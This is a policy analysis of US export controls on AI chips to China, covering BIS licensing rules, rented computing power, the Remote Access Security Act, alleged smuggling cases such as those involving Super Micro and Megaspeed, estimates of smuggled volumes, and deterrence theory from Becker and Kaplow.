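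The January terms still seem to be in force, since the main changes in the November 2026 rule concern other matters. BIS has used them generously. Records released by a House committee show that it approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. If so, BIS may have scrutinized exports less than the long list of conditions suggests.

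The records mark the chips as "Approved, not shipped", and deliveries were slow to begin. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The Chinese government was also limiting imports. It let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's US licenses reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong might satisfy both governments, since it is outside the mainland but counts as China under the US rules.

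Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the third quarter. It then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), and its November forecast included no further licensed sales. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved. US approvals therefore still allow sales under the January terms, but Nvidia isn't making any.

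### Purchases by overseas subsidiaries

The 2022 chip controls depended mainly on where a chip was going. A Chinese company couldn't import A100s without a license, but its subsidiary in Singapore could buy them for a data center there. Engineers in Beijing could then use the chips over the internet. In 2023 BIS cited "credible open source reporting" that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centers abroad.

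The US government responded with the headquarters test, which extended the license requirement to Chinese companies and their subsidiaries almost anywhere in the world. In countries without a general license requirement, such as Singapore at the time, the test applied only if the seller knew that the buyer or its parent company was based in China. A seller who reasonably believed a false account of who owned the buyer would not have broken the rule.

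BIS also required licenses for advanced chips going to 43 more countries. CSIS singles out Kyrgyzstan, which normally traded few chips but had seen an unusual increase. BIS expected to approve most applications from these countries unless the buyer had a Chinese parent company. The requirement let BIS look for buyers connected to China, but buyers with no such connection, such as a Kyrgyz bank, also had to wait for a license they would probably get.

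Exporters can apply a threshold such as 4,800 TPP with a defined calculation, but the headquarters test requires them to research a company's ownership. BIS introduced the test before it knew how well exporters could do that research. In the same rule, it asked for comments on how to define a headquarters and whether exporters could get the information they needed.

The test made it harder for Chinese companies to own chips abroad, but they could still use chips that a foreign company owned.

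### Rented computing power

The EAR controls the movement of goods, software and technology. BIS's 2009 opinion that renting out computing power is not an export is consistent with this, because the customer sends in data and receives results while the chips stay where they are and keep the same owner. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS treated software similarly. A foreign customer could use a program on an American server without an export taking place, as long as the customer couldn't download it or receive its code, a license key or controlled technology.

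This distinction makes sense for most controlled goods, because a buyer needs to possess them to benefit from them. If a factory in Shenzhen used a machine tool in Malaysia, for example, someone would still have to ship the finished parts. Possession matters much less for chips, because a developer in Shenzhen can train a model on chips in Malaysia and download the result.

No reliable public total exists for how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, but press reports suggest that it is large. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend about $6.8 billion that year on AI computing outside China. This figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a report of a private company's plans. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a local data center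 that would serve INF Tech, an AI developer in Shanghai. If each chip had the B200's TPP of 36,000, together they provided about 83 million TPP, roughly seven times the amount that now triggers the data center control.

BIS knew about the problem by October 2023, when it asked cloud companies how they could identify customers who were developing powerful AI models and what rules might be practical. It did not introduce the control on foreign data centers until the November 2026 rule.

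That control still leaves some lawful workarounds. If ten unconnected operators each rented 757 H100s to the same Chinese developer, none would exceed the limit, but the developer would have 7,570 chips. Training one large model across ten separate data centers would be difficult. Running a finished model for customers would be much easier, because each site could answer different requests.

### The Remote Access Security Act

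The November 2026 rule controls the chips that go into a data center, not their rental. It therefore seems not to cover chips that stay in the United States. If an American cloud company rents chips in Virginia to a Chinese customer, no one has exported the chips or transferred them within a foreign country.

The U.S. House's *Remote Access Security Act* would give BIS clear authority over the rental by adding "remote access" to the activities that ECRA lets the Commerce Department control. The term covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It includes "negligent" as well as deliberate access, but the bill provides that this doesn't weaken what prosecutors must prove about a defendant's state of mind in a criminal case.

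The bill would give BIS a more direct way to control rentals, though it wouldn't ban any itself. BIS would first have to write rules specifying which chips, customers and amounts of computing power were covered. It would have to keep two congressional committees informed but wouldn't need their approval. The resulting rules could be just as complicated as the current ones.

The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to the legislation tracker The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page. The Senate referred it to its banking committee, where it remained in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. It doesn't appear to have advanced since then. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

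### Would a broader line have left fewer gaps?

A numerical threshold is easy for an honest exporter to apply, but it also lets a chip designer see exactly what to change to avoid the controls. Much of the complexity in 3A090 comes from BIS's attempts to prevent such redesigns. The performance density criterion makes it harder to avoid the controls by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones, and the notification tier covers chips just below the main threshold. Removing these conditions without changing anything else would make the old workarounds legal again.

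Critics can reply that BIS needed so many conditions because it wrote the first rule too narrowly. If in 2022 it had required a license for every data center chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more sold to China or to a company with a Chinese parent, the A800, H800 and H20 would all have needed licenses. Exporters wouldn't have had to calculate performance density or work out which tier a chip belonged to, and BIS could have controlled the H20 without a private letter.

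A lower TPP limit would have made the rules more expensive to avoid. Nvidia could still have designed a chip with a TPP of 1,590, but a buyer would have needed about ten of them to match the processing power of one H100, compared with about seven H20s. The buyer would also have had to pay for more servers, electricity and networking.

BIS considered this tradeoff in 2023. One commenter argued that simpler controls would work better because complexity leads to misunderstandings and violations. Replying to another commenter, BIS acknowledged that focused controls "can be more complex than the imposition of broad controls", but said it had chosen them to avoid harming civilian trade. BIS also received complaints that the 2022 rule was already too broad. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would replace American companies.

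The harm to civilian trade would have depended on how BIS treated consumer products. Nvidia's RTX 4070, a graphics card for video games that went on sale in 2023 for about $600, has a TPP of nearly 1,900, so a 1,600 line for all chips would have covered it. Exempting chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centers would have protected gamers, but exporters would still have had to decide which chips those are, the one judgment they now have to make when they classify a chip. Any fixed line also covers more ordinary products as chips improve, so BIS would have had to keep revising it even if no one tried to avoid it.

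The case for a broader rule is strongest for chip design, where it would have prevented the main workarounds of 2022 to 2025 with a simpler test. The case is much weaker for subsidiaries and rentals, because even with a lower TPP threshold, sellers would still need to know who owns the buyer and who will use the chips. BIS could avoid those questions only by restricting sales to every foreign data center, including those with no Chinese customers.

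## How chips are smuggled through intermediaries and third countries

Chinese buyers have also obtained chips that the rules plainly barred. The usual method in the court cases is diversion, in which a company in a permitted place buys the chips and someone then sends them to China without a license. American prosecutors have announced at least six such cases involving AI chips since August 2025, and Singapore and Taiwan have brought their own. A few defendants have pleaded guilty, but most of the public record is still allegations.

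### From the chip designer to the data center

Nvidia designs its chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. Avellar and Grunewald describe several routes from there to a data center. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and others buy complete servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE. The rest buy through distributors, which usually sell to resellers rather than to the final customer. There are only a few big distributors, such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but the resellers are mostly small companies scattered around the world.

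A seller normally knows only its direct customer. Nvidia knows which server builder took its chips, and the builder knows who ordered the servers and where it delivered them. If the customer is a reseller, the builder has to rely on the reseller's word about who will use the servers, and the reseller has a reason to lie if the truth would stop the sale.

A maker can lose track of the final user even before the chips leave the United States. In several American cases, the accused allegedly bought the chips through a company in California, Florida or Texas. A seller with an American customer doesn't need an export license unless it knows the chips are going abroad. The buyer, who in these cases was the alleged smuggler, is responsible for getting the license.

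Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at its "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). His description fits the ordinary chain, in which Nvidia sells to a builder, the builder to a reseller and the reseller to a user. It fits the criminal cases less well, because prosecutors have accused a co-founder of one of Nvidia's direct customers and, in Taiwan, a manager at Nvidia itself.

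### The Super Micro case

The largest case involves servers built by Super Micro, a California company. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

The alleged scheme ran through an unnamed company in Southeast Asia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Liaw and Chang told the company's executives to order servers as if the company would use them itself. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to the Southeast Asian company. That company then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. To get the orders approved, the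 defendants and the executives gave Super Micro false documents that named the Southeast Asian company as the final user.

Prosecutors specifically said that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on May 15, which may explain the hurry. News reports often say that $2.5 billion of servers were diverted, but in the March announcement that figure is the value of everything the Southeast Asian company bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. The true total could be anywhere between the two figures.

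In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team checked the customer's storage site and recorded 2,107 servers there, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say that the real servers had already gone to China and that the team had counted non-working "dummy" replicas that the defendants had put in their place. According to the indictment, one of the auditors was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

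Some of the same replicas were used again in December 2025, when the Commerce Department inspected the site. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and others preparing them beforehand, and Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm. The U.S. Department of Justice calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but doesn't say whether it worked. The indictment followed about three months later.

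Counting boxes and reading serial numbers would catch a customer that had simply sold its servers, but not one that had prepared for the visit. If the charges are true, one of Super Micro's founders was also helping the customer deceive the company's compliance team.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). His four counts include conspiracies to break the export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang is a fugitive, and prosecutors believe he lives in Taiwan. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which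 says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme.

### The order for Megaspeed

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors expanded the case with a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one. It charges Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman, with conspiring with Liaw and Chang to divert servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says they did so partly for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and its customers.

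Shao allegedly paid for the servers and arranged their shipment to China. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), he used his own companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China. One of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, and prosecutors say some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military.

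Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Prosecutors say Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed couldn't pass Super Micro's checks. They allege that Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

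If that is true, Super Micro's staff identified the right customer, but the hold failed because it applied only to orders in Megaspeed's name. The message would also be strong evidence of willfulness, because someone who arranges for another buyer to place an order that Super Micro had blocked can't easily claim to have misunderstood the rules.

The sellers also didn't coordinate their checks on Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, about four months after Super Micro's hold. Huang has said Nvidia did so because Megaspeed wouldn't open some boxes. A customer refused by one seller can try another, and the first seller has no general duty to warn its competitors.

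The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) calls this the most direct link so far between Megaspeed and illegal diversion. US authorities had been investigating the company since 2024. They haven't charged Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful. Shao is a fugitive and is probably in China.

The indictment doesn't accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part. A week before it became public, Huang told Congress he had seen no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips. Congress is scrutinizing the companies' relationship, partly because Huang has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed until 2025. The indictment doesn't accuse her of wrongdoing either. Nvidia has delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export violations.

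### The case against Greg Lui

On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. The indictment charges him with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, conspiring to break the export controls, and conspiring to launder money, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). There appears to be no verdict or plea yet.

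*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that EarthMade allegedly bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Lui and others allegedly submitted false documents naming acceptable users and destinations. Lui allegedly paid about $7.6 million for one order of 27 servers, which left Los Angeles for Kuala Lumpur. Someone else in the scheme later told an official in Malaysia that a Chinese buyer had received them.

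EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally move other people's goods, so payments this large from them should have raised questions. EarthMade's bank was in a better position to notice than the builder that sold EarthMade the servers, because the builder would have seen only payments from an American reseller.

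Shipments to Malaysia and Singapore generally needed no license at that time. Prosecutors in a Los Angeles case said that paperwork naming either country appeared valid when the goods left the United States, EconoTimes reports. A smuggler could therefore avoid applying for a license by writing one false destination.

### Other American prosecutions

The remaining cases are smaller, and they vary mainly in how the accused allegedly disguised the buyer or the goods.

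- Los Angeles, August 2025: Prosecutors charged two people who ran a company in El Monte, California, with sending H100s and other Nvidia processors to China without licenses, through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia.
- Tampa, November 2025: Prosecutors charged four people over about 400 Nvidia A100s that reached China by way of Malaysia and Thailand, and over two further shipments that investigators stopped. The buyer on paper was a Florida company called Janford Realtor. It had never completed a real-estate deal, according to prosecutors.
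- Houston, December 2025: Prosecutors announced the case over $160 million of H100s and H200s in which a judge later demanded White House records. A Texas businessman and his company had already pleaded guilty. Prosecutors say that workers at an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a brand that doesn't exist.
- March 2026: Prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to get millions of dollars of chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand. MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026), from a Maryland law-enforcement intelligence center, describes the charges.

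EconoTimes counted 14 defendants across five of the American prosecutions by December 1, 2026. These cases had led to guilty pleas and judgments, but also to a ruling that excluded key evidence.

The Tampa case is the clearest example of a seller who could have asked more questions. A real-estate company has little use for hundreds of AI chips, and an internet search might have raised doubts. The Houston case shows the limits of a seller's checks. If someone relabels the goods after the sale, even a careful seller won't see it, and neither will a customs officer unless they open the boxes and recognize the hardware.

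### The B300 servers in Taiwan

On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in Taiwan, brought charges over the export to China of Super Micro servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that nine people were charged, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight.

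*AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan* (Mills, 2026) reports that 74 servers from an order of 130 went to China, some through Indonesia and Japan and others directly. Taiwanese authorities stopped the other 56 at the border.

Nvidia and Super Micro both inspect a customer's site in person when an order exceeds eight servers. Prosecutors say that the Nvidia manager they call the "core figure" and a Super Micro employee staged one of these inspections by taking unsuspecting colleagues to a real data center where the supposed customer had leased far too little space for the servers. Super Micro approved the sale after the manager reported that the inspection was complete.

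The alleged deception in the American case involved replica servers in a warehouse in Southeast Asia. In the Taiwanese case, the data center was real, and the alleged lie was about how much of it the customer used. An inspector could have discovered that lie from the lease, without examining any hardware.

Prosecutors put the illegal profit at more than $21.2 million, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Prosecutors Charge Eight Over Alleged Diversion of 130 Servers* (2026). That is about $286,000 for each server that reached China. Mills reports that a B300 server sells for around $1 million in China, roughly double the American price, which would leave a gap of about $500,000. The two figures could both be right if other people in the chain took a share, or if these servers sold for less than usual.

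### Why third countries matter

Most AI servers that pass through Southeast Asia do so for lawful reasons, and the trade is so large that illegal shipments don't stand out. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18 percent of its revenue, about $23.7 billion, to customers billed in Singapore. It shipped less than 2 percent of its sales there, because multinational companies often pay from Singapore for servers that go elsewhere. One percent of the amount billed in Singapore is about $237 million, not much less than the total in the Lui case.

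Chips can be billed in one country and shipped to another, so an investigator can tell little from a Singapore invoice about where the chips are and also needs the shipping records. A difference between the billing and shipping locations isn't evidence of smuggling.

American investigators have no police powers abroad, so they need the host government's permission to inspect a site. They may also be unable to arrest the accused, because the United States has no extradition treaty with China or Taiwan, where prosecutors believe Shao and Chang are.

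Local police can enforce only local law. According to Mills, breaking American chip controls isn't a crime in Taiwan, so the Keelung prosecutors mostly relied on breach of trust and forgery. They requested sentences of up to five years for seven of the defendants, much less than the maximum of 20 years Liaw faces on the export conspiracy charge alone.

Breach of trust is an awkward substitute for an export offense because it treats the employer as the victim of a disloyal employee. The prosecutors could accuse the Nvidia manager of deceiving his employer, but they couldn't use the same charge if a company's owners had decided to sell to China themselves. Forgery requires a false document. A company that openly sold chips to Shenzhen with accurate papers would commit neither crime, though it might break Taiwan's own trade rules.

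In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. Officials said the servers were worth about $390 million and had gone on to Malaysia. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls as such, but it can prosecute someone who deceives a supplier on its territory. It has also detained Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, as Jensen Huang acknowledged in his testimony.

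Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country, and exporters have to give 30 days' notice. A company that sends servers containing these chips from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen without a permit therefore breaks Malaysian law. In principle, this is a better legal basis for prosecuting smugglers than Taiwan's or Singapore's, because prosecutors don't have to prove that someone deceived an employer or supplier.

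| Place | Main step | Legal basis | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Charged three men in February 2025 | Fraud on suppliers | Needs a lie to a supplier |
| Malaysia | Permit requirement from July 2025 | Its own export law | Depends on Malaysian checks |
| Taiwan | Charged eight or nine people in August 2026 and stopped 56 servers | Breach of trust and forgery | Needs a betrayed employer or a false document |

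A permit rule has little effect unless officials look for unpermitted shipments, and Malaysia is so far better known for its rule than for any prosecution. Taiwan has achieved more in practice, since its officers intercepted 56 servers. Both governments also have their own reasons to be careful. They want data centers and chip investment, and a reputation for leakage could bring American restrictions on all their companies. BIS has already put Malaysia and Singapore, but not Taiwan, under its new five-country license requirement.

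### How many chips reach China

In the most careful public estimate, a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number of AI chips smuggled to China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Because no one has an actual count, they had to infer the total from reported deals and other signs of the trade, so the upper end of their range is more than ten times the lower.

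In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the deals that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the previous three months. That figure is a minimum based on documents the newspaper saw, so it doesn't show how much other trade there was. The quarter may also have been busier than usual, so it may not be typical of a whole year.

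The court cases offer a rough check. Lui's order of 27 servers cost about $281,000 per server, or $35,000 per chip if each held eight. At that price:

- The 140,000 chips in the median estimate for 2024 would have cost about $4.9 billion.
- The $300 million in the Lui case would have bought about 8,500 chips over two years.
- The $510 million of Super Micro servers would have held about 14,500 chips, or about 8,000 if they were newer models costing $500,000 each.

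The Lui, Houston and Super Micro cases together involve about $1 billion of alleged smuggling between 2023 and 2025, or about $3 billion if every server that the Southeast Asian company bought went to China. Even the higher figure is less than the median estimate implies for 2024 alone. Either prosecutors have found only part of the trade or the median is too high. The lower end of the range, 10,000 chips, looks too low if the charges are true, because the Super Micro case alone allegedly involved about that many in a few weeks of 2025.

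None of these figures measures how much computing power China gained. A B300 is several times as powerful as an A100, and some chips may sit unused or break without official support. The estimates also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### What failed in each case

Nine alleged schemes are documented well enough to compare, counting the order for Megaspeed separately from the Southeast Asian company's purchases. Most involve more than one failure, so the table gives the one that seems to have mattered most. A "gap in coverage" means that exports to the declared destination needed no license, so no official had to approve the shipment. The last column shows whether the five-country license requirement would have covered the alleged route if it had existed at the time.

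| Main failure | Case | Legal action so far | Covered by the five-country license? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear rule | None | None | Not applicable |
| Gap in coverage | Greg Lui | Charged, October 2026 | Yes |
| Gap in coverage | El Monte company | Two people charged, August 2025 | Yes |
| Gap in coverage | Zheng, Kelly and English | Charged, March 2026 | Yes |
| False statement | Houston | Guilty pleas by one man and his company; two others charged | Probably not |
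| False statement | Singapore fraud case | Three people charged, February 2025 | Yes |
| False statement | Order for Megaspeed through a Japanese company | Three people charged, December 2026 | Not for delivery to Japan |
| Weak customer checks | Tampa | Four people charged, November 2025 | Yes |
| Failed inspection | Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case | One guilty plea; two others charged | Probably |
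| Failed inspection | Taiwan | Eight or nine people charged, August 2026 | For Indonesia, but not Japan |

The table lists no cases under unclear rules. The accused allegedly used false users, false labels or front companies, which people rarely do when they believe a sale is lawful. Nobody seems to have been unsure whether an H100 could go to China without a license, so clearer definitions of performance density or "linked" data centers would have made no difference to any of these cases.

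A broader and therefore simpler rule would have had some effect. The five-country requirement would have applied to at least part of the alleged route in seven of the nine cases. Lui would have had to apply for a license to ship to Malaysia or break the law as soon as the servers left Los Angeles.

That doesn't mean the seven cases would have been prevented. Someone willing to give a supplier false documents might give BIS the same ones, and the agency approves many applications without visiting the customer. In the Super Micro case, the customer allegedly kept up its story through an audit and a government inspection, so it could probably have lied on an application too. Smugglers can also switch to routes through countries that aren't on the list, such as Japan, which already appears in two of the cases.

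Licensing would have helped most where the smugglers' cover story was implausible. A BIS officer reviewing an export of A100s by Janford Realtor might well have asked why a real-estate company was exporting them. In the Taiwanese case, a license application for Indonesia might have led someone to compare the number of servers with the space the customer leased. Perhaps two or three of the nine cases would have ended early this way, but that is a guess, since it depends on how carefully an overstretched agency would have read the applications.

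Prosecuted cases are also a biased sample, especially for judging how common honest mistakes are. Prosecutors have to prove willfulness, so they choose cases with lies and incriminating messages. A company that misread a rule is more likely to settle with BIS, as Seagate and Bosch did, or to go unnoticed. Criminal cases would therefore include few or no honest mistakes even if such mistakes were common.

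The sample also over-represents schemes that involved someone who could be arrested in the United States, or an insider whose messages investigators could obtain. A Malaysian reseller who sells 50 servers to a Chinese buyer for cash may involve neither. If replica servers completely fooled inspectors, BIS would record the visit as a favorable end-use check.

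## What theory and other fields say about simple rules and deterrence

None of the people charged with smuggling AI chips seems to have misunderstood the law, so clearer wording alone would probably not have stopped them. A simpler rule could still deter smugglers if it helped BIS catch more of them. Economists and legal scholars have studied this question since the 1960s, and some evidence comes from banking, tax and the sanctions on Russia.

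### When a breach pays

The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more that way than by using their time and money on something else. He meant this to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offenses as well as robbery. In his model an offender can expect:

Expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

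Here p is the chance of punishment, Y is the gain from the offense, f is the penalty in money terms, and U is how much the person values a given sum. The formula includes Y whether or not the offender is punished, so any gain the government confiscates counts as part of f. For someone who cares only about the average result and not about risk, the breach pays if the gain exceeds what the person could earn lawfully by more than p × f.

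The chance of punishment combines several things the government has to get right. Becker mentions discovery, apprehension and conviction. For an export violation, a useful division is:

Chance of punishment = chance that BIS notices × chance that it investigates what it notices × chance that the government proves what it investigates

### A worked example

Suppose the Malaysian operator is thinking of selling 40 of its servers to a buyer in Shenzhen. All the figures here are illustrative:

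- The operator would make $100,000 more per server than on a lawful sale, or $4 million in total.
- The penalty would be worth $30 million, counting fines, lost business and the prospect of prison.
- BIS notices 20 percent of such sales.
- It investigates 50 percent of those it notices.
- The government proves 50 percent of the cases it investigates.

The overall chance of punishment is 5 percent, so the expected penalty is $1.5 million and the sale is still profitable. To deter it, the government would have to raise that chance above 13.3 percent, which is the $4 million gain divided by the $30 million penalty.

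| Illustrative case | Noticed | Investigated | Proved | Overall chance | Expected penalty | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% | $1.5 million | No |
| Certain investigation | 20% | 100% | 50% | 10% | $3 million | No |
| Certain proof | 20% | 50% | 100% | 10% | $3 million | No |
| More noticing | 60% | 50% | 50% | 15% | $4.5 million | Yes |
| More investigation and proof | 20% | 80% | 90% | 14.4% | $4.32 million | Yes |

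Doubling any one of the three chances doubles the expected penalty. But the chances of investigation and proof start at 50 percent, so each can at most double, and raising only one of them to 100 percent wouldn't make the sale unprofitable. The chance of noticing has more room to rise, and with no other change, the sale becomes unprofitable once BIS notices a little over 53 percent of such sales.

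The answer depends on which chance is lowest to begin with. If BIS noticed 60 percent of these sales and investigated half of those, and the government proved a tenth of the cases investigated, the overall chance of a sale leading to a proven case would be 3 percent. Raising the chance of proof to 50 percent would then be enough to deter the sale.

Noticing violations is probably the weakest of the three for smuggling, since prosecutors seem to have found only part of the trade but often had strong evidence in the cases they brought. Proof may be the weakest under the data center rule, because BIS can notice a large Chinese tenant and still struggle to prove what the chip seller knew.

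The model also shows that no rule would work when a company can gain more from a violation than it can lose. Suppose a trading company in Kuala Lumpur has $2 million in assets and owners whom the United States can't arrest. It can't lose more than $2 million, however large the fine, so a $4 million profit is worth taking even if BIS is certain to catch it.

### What a simpler rule can change

A simpler rule helps BIS notice a breach if it makes the breach visible in records BIS already receives. Until November 2026, an export filing for 100 servers going to Malaysia looked the same whether or not the buyer was honest. Most such shipments now need a license, so software can search for filings without one. But a smuggler who lies on the license application will still have a filing that looks right. If someone later moves the servers out of a warehouse in Malaysia, no American filing records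 it, however simple the rule is.

Simpler rules can also make an investigation more likely by reducing the time each case takes. If a case about tenants and linked data centers takes an agent six months and a case about a missing license takes one month, the agent can handle six times as many of the simpler cases. Less time is saved if the simpler rule is also broader, because BIS then has more license applications to read.

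The most direct effect of a flat license requirement is to make violations easier to prove, because BIS does not have to show what the seller knew. In a criminal case, a defendant will also find it harder to claim that he misread a short, clear rule.

Congress could instead raise the penalty. In the example, doubling it to $60 million would have the same effect as doubling any of the chances. Becker pointed out that catching more offenders requires more spending on police and courts, while a fine costs society almost nothing because it only transfers money. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is therefore a very low chance of a very high fine.

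He also gave reasons not to take this to the extreme. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems too harsh. People who enjoy risk respond more to a percentage increase in the chance of punishment than to the same percentage increase in the penalty. Early studies of seven serious crimes in the United States found that pattern, but nobody has measured it for chip smugglers. Higher fines also don't solve the problem of the trading company with $2 million.

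By contrast, an ordinary distributor that would make only $10,000 extra per server by ignoring the rules would gain $400,000 on 40 servers, well below the expected penalty of $1.5 million. That penalty already deters such a company, so the main risk from complexity is that the company might break a rule by mistake or turn down a lawful sale.

### Deciding before or after the sale

People call a law complex when it is detailed and also when it is vague. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, separated the two. In his terms, a rule tells people in advance what they may do, while a standard leaves a court or agency to decide after they have acted. The number of distinctions a law makes is a separate question, and the chip controls include all four combinations:

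| | Decided in advance | Decided afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Few distinctions | A license for advanced chips going to Malaysia | "Robust due diligence" |
| Many distinctions | The TPP and performance density thresholds | Whether data centers are "linked" |

Louis Kaplow, who teaches law and economics at Harvard, argued that the choice between rules and standards depends largely on how often a situation comes up. Writing a good rule takes research, but the government pays for it only once, and people then save money each time they apply the rule. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), which summarizes this work, gives the example of dry cleaners. Thousands of small shops should be told exactly how to dispose of their chemicals, because none of them could afford to study the question alone. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, a general ban on dangerous disposal may be enough.

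By this reasoning, BIS was right to use numbers to classify chips, since companies sell the same few models repeatedly. The case for leaving "robust due diligence" undefined is weaker. Every large chip sale involves checking a buyer, so hundreds of companies now pay lawyers to guess at an answer that BIS could give once. However, smugglers could use a list of required checks to learn exactly what to prepare for. Kaplow similarly argues that precise advance guidance can help people evade taxes.

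Frequent revision weakens the argument for rules because BIS has to rewrite them and companies have to relearn them. Kaplow doesn't think this is a reason to do without rules, since guidance that lasts two years is still useful for two years. His reasoning presumably applies less to the Affiliates Rule, which was in force for six weeks.

### Who bothers to learn a detailed rule

*A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (Kaplow 1995) analyzes how much detail a law should have. More detail lets the government treat harmful and harmless conduct differently, but it also makes the law harder for people to understand and for courts to apply. Some people will decide that learning the law isn't worth the effort.

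In Kaplow's account, whether people learn a rule depends on what they stand to gain from the activity. Those with little to gain give it up without finding out whether it is legal, and those with a great deal to gain go ahead without finding out. Those in between pay to learn the rule and then mostly follow it.

In the chip trade, a small reseller might refuse a Kyrgyz bank's order for two servers because checking the rules would cost more than the profit. A smuggler who expects to make millions won't care how the regulations define performance density. Companies like Dell, and ordinary sales staff at Super Micro, will learn the details because they have a steady lawful business to protect. Simplifying the rules would therefore help the small reseller most and the smuggler least.

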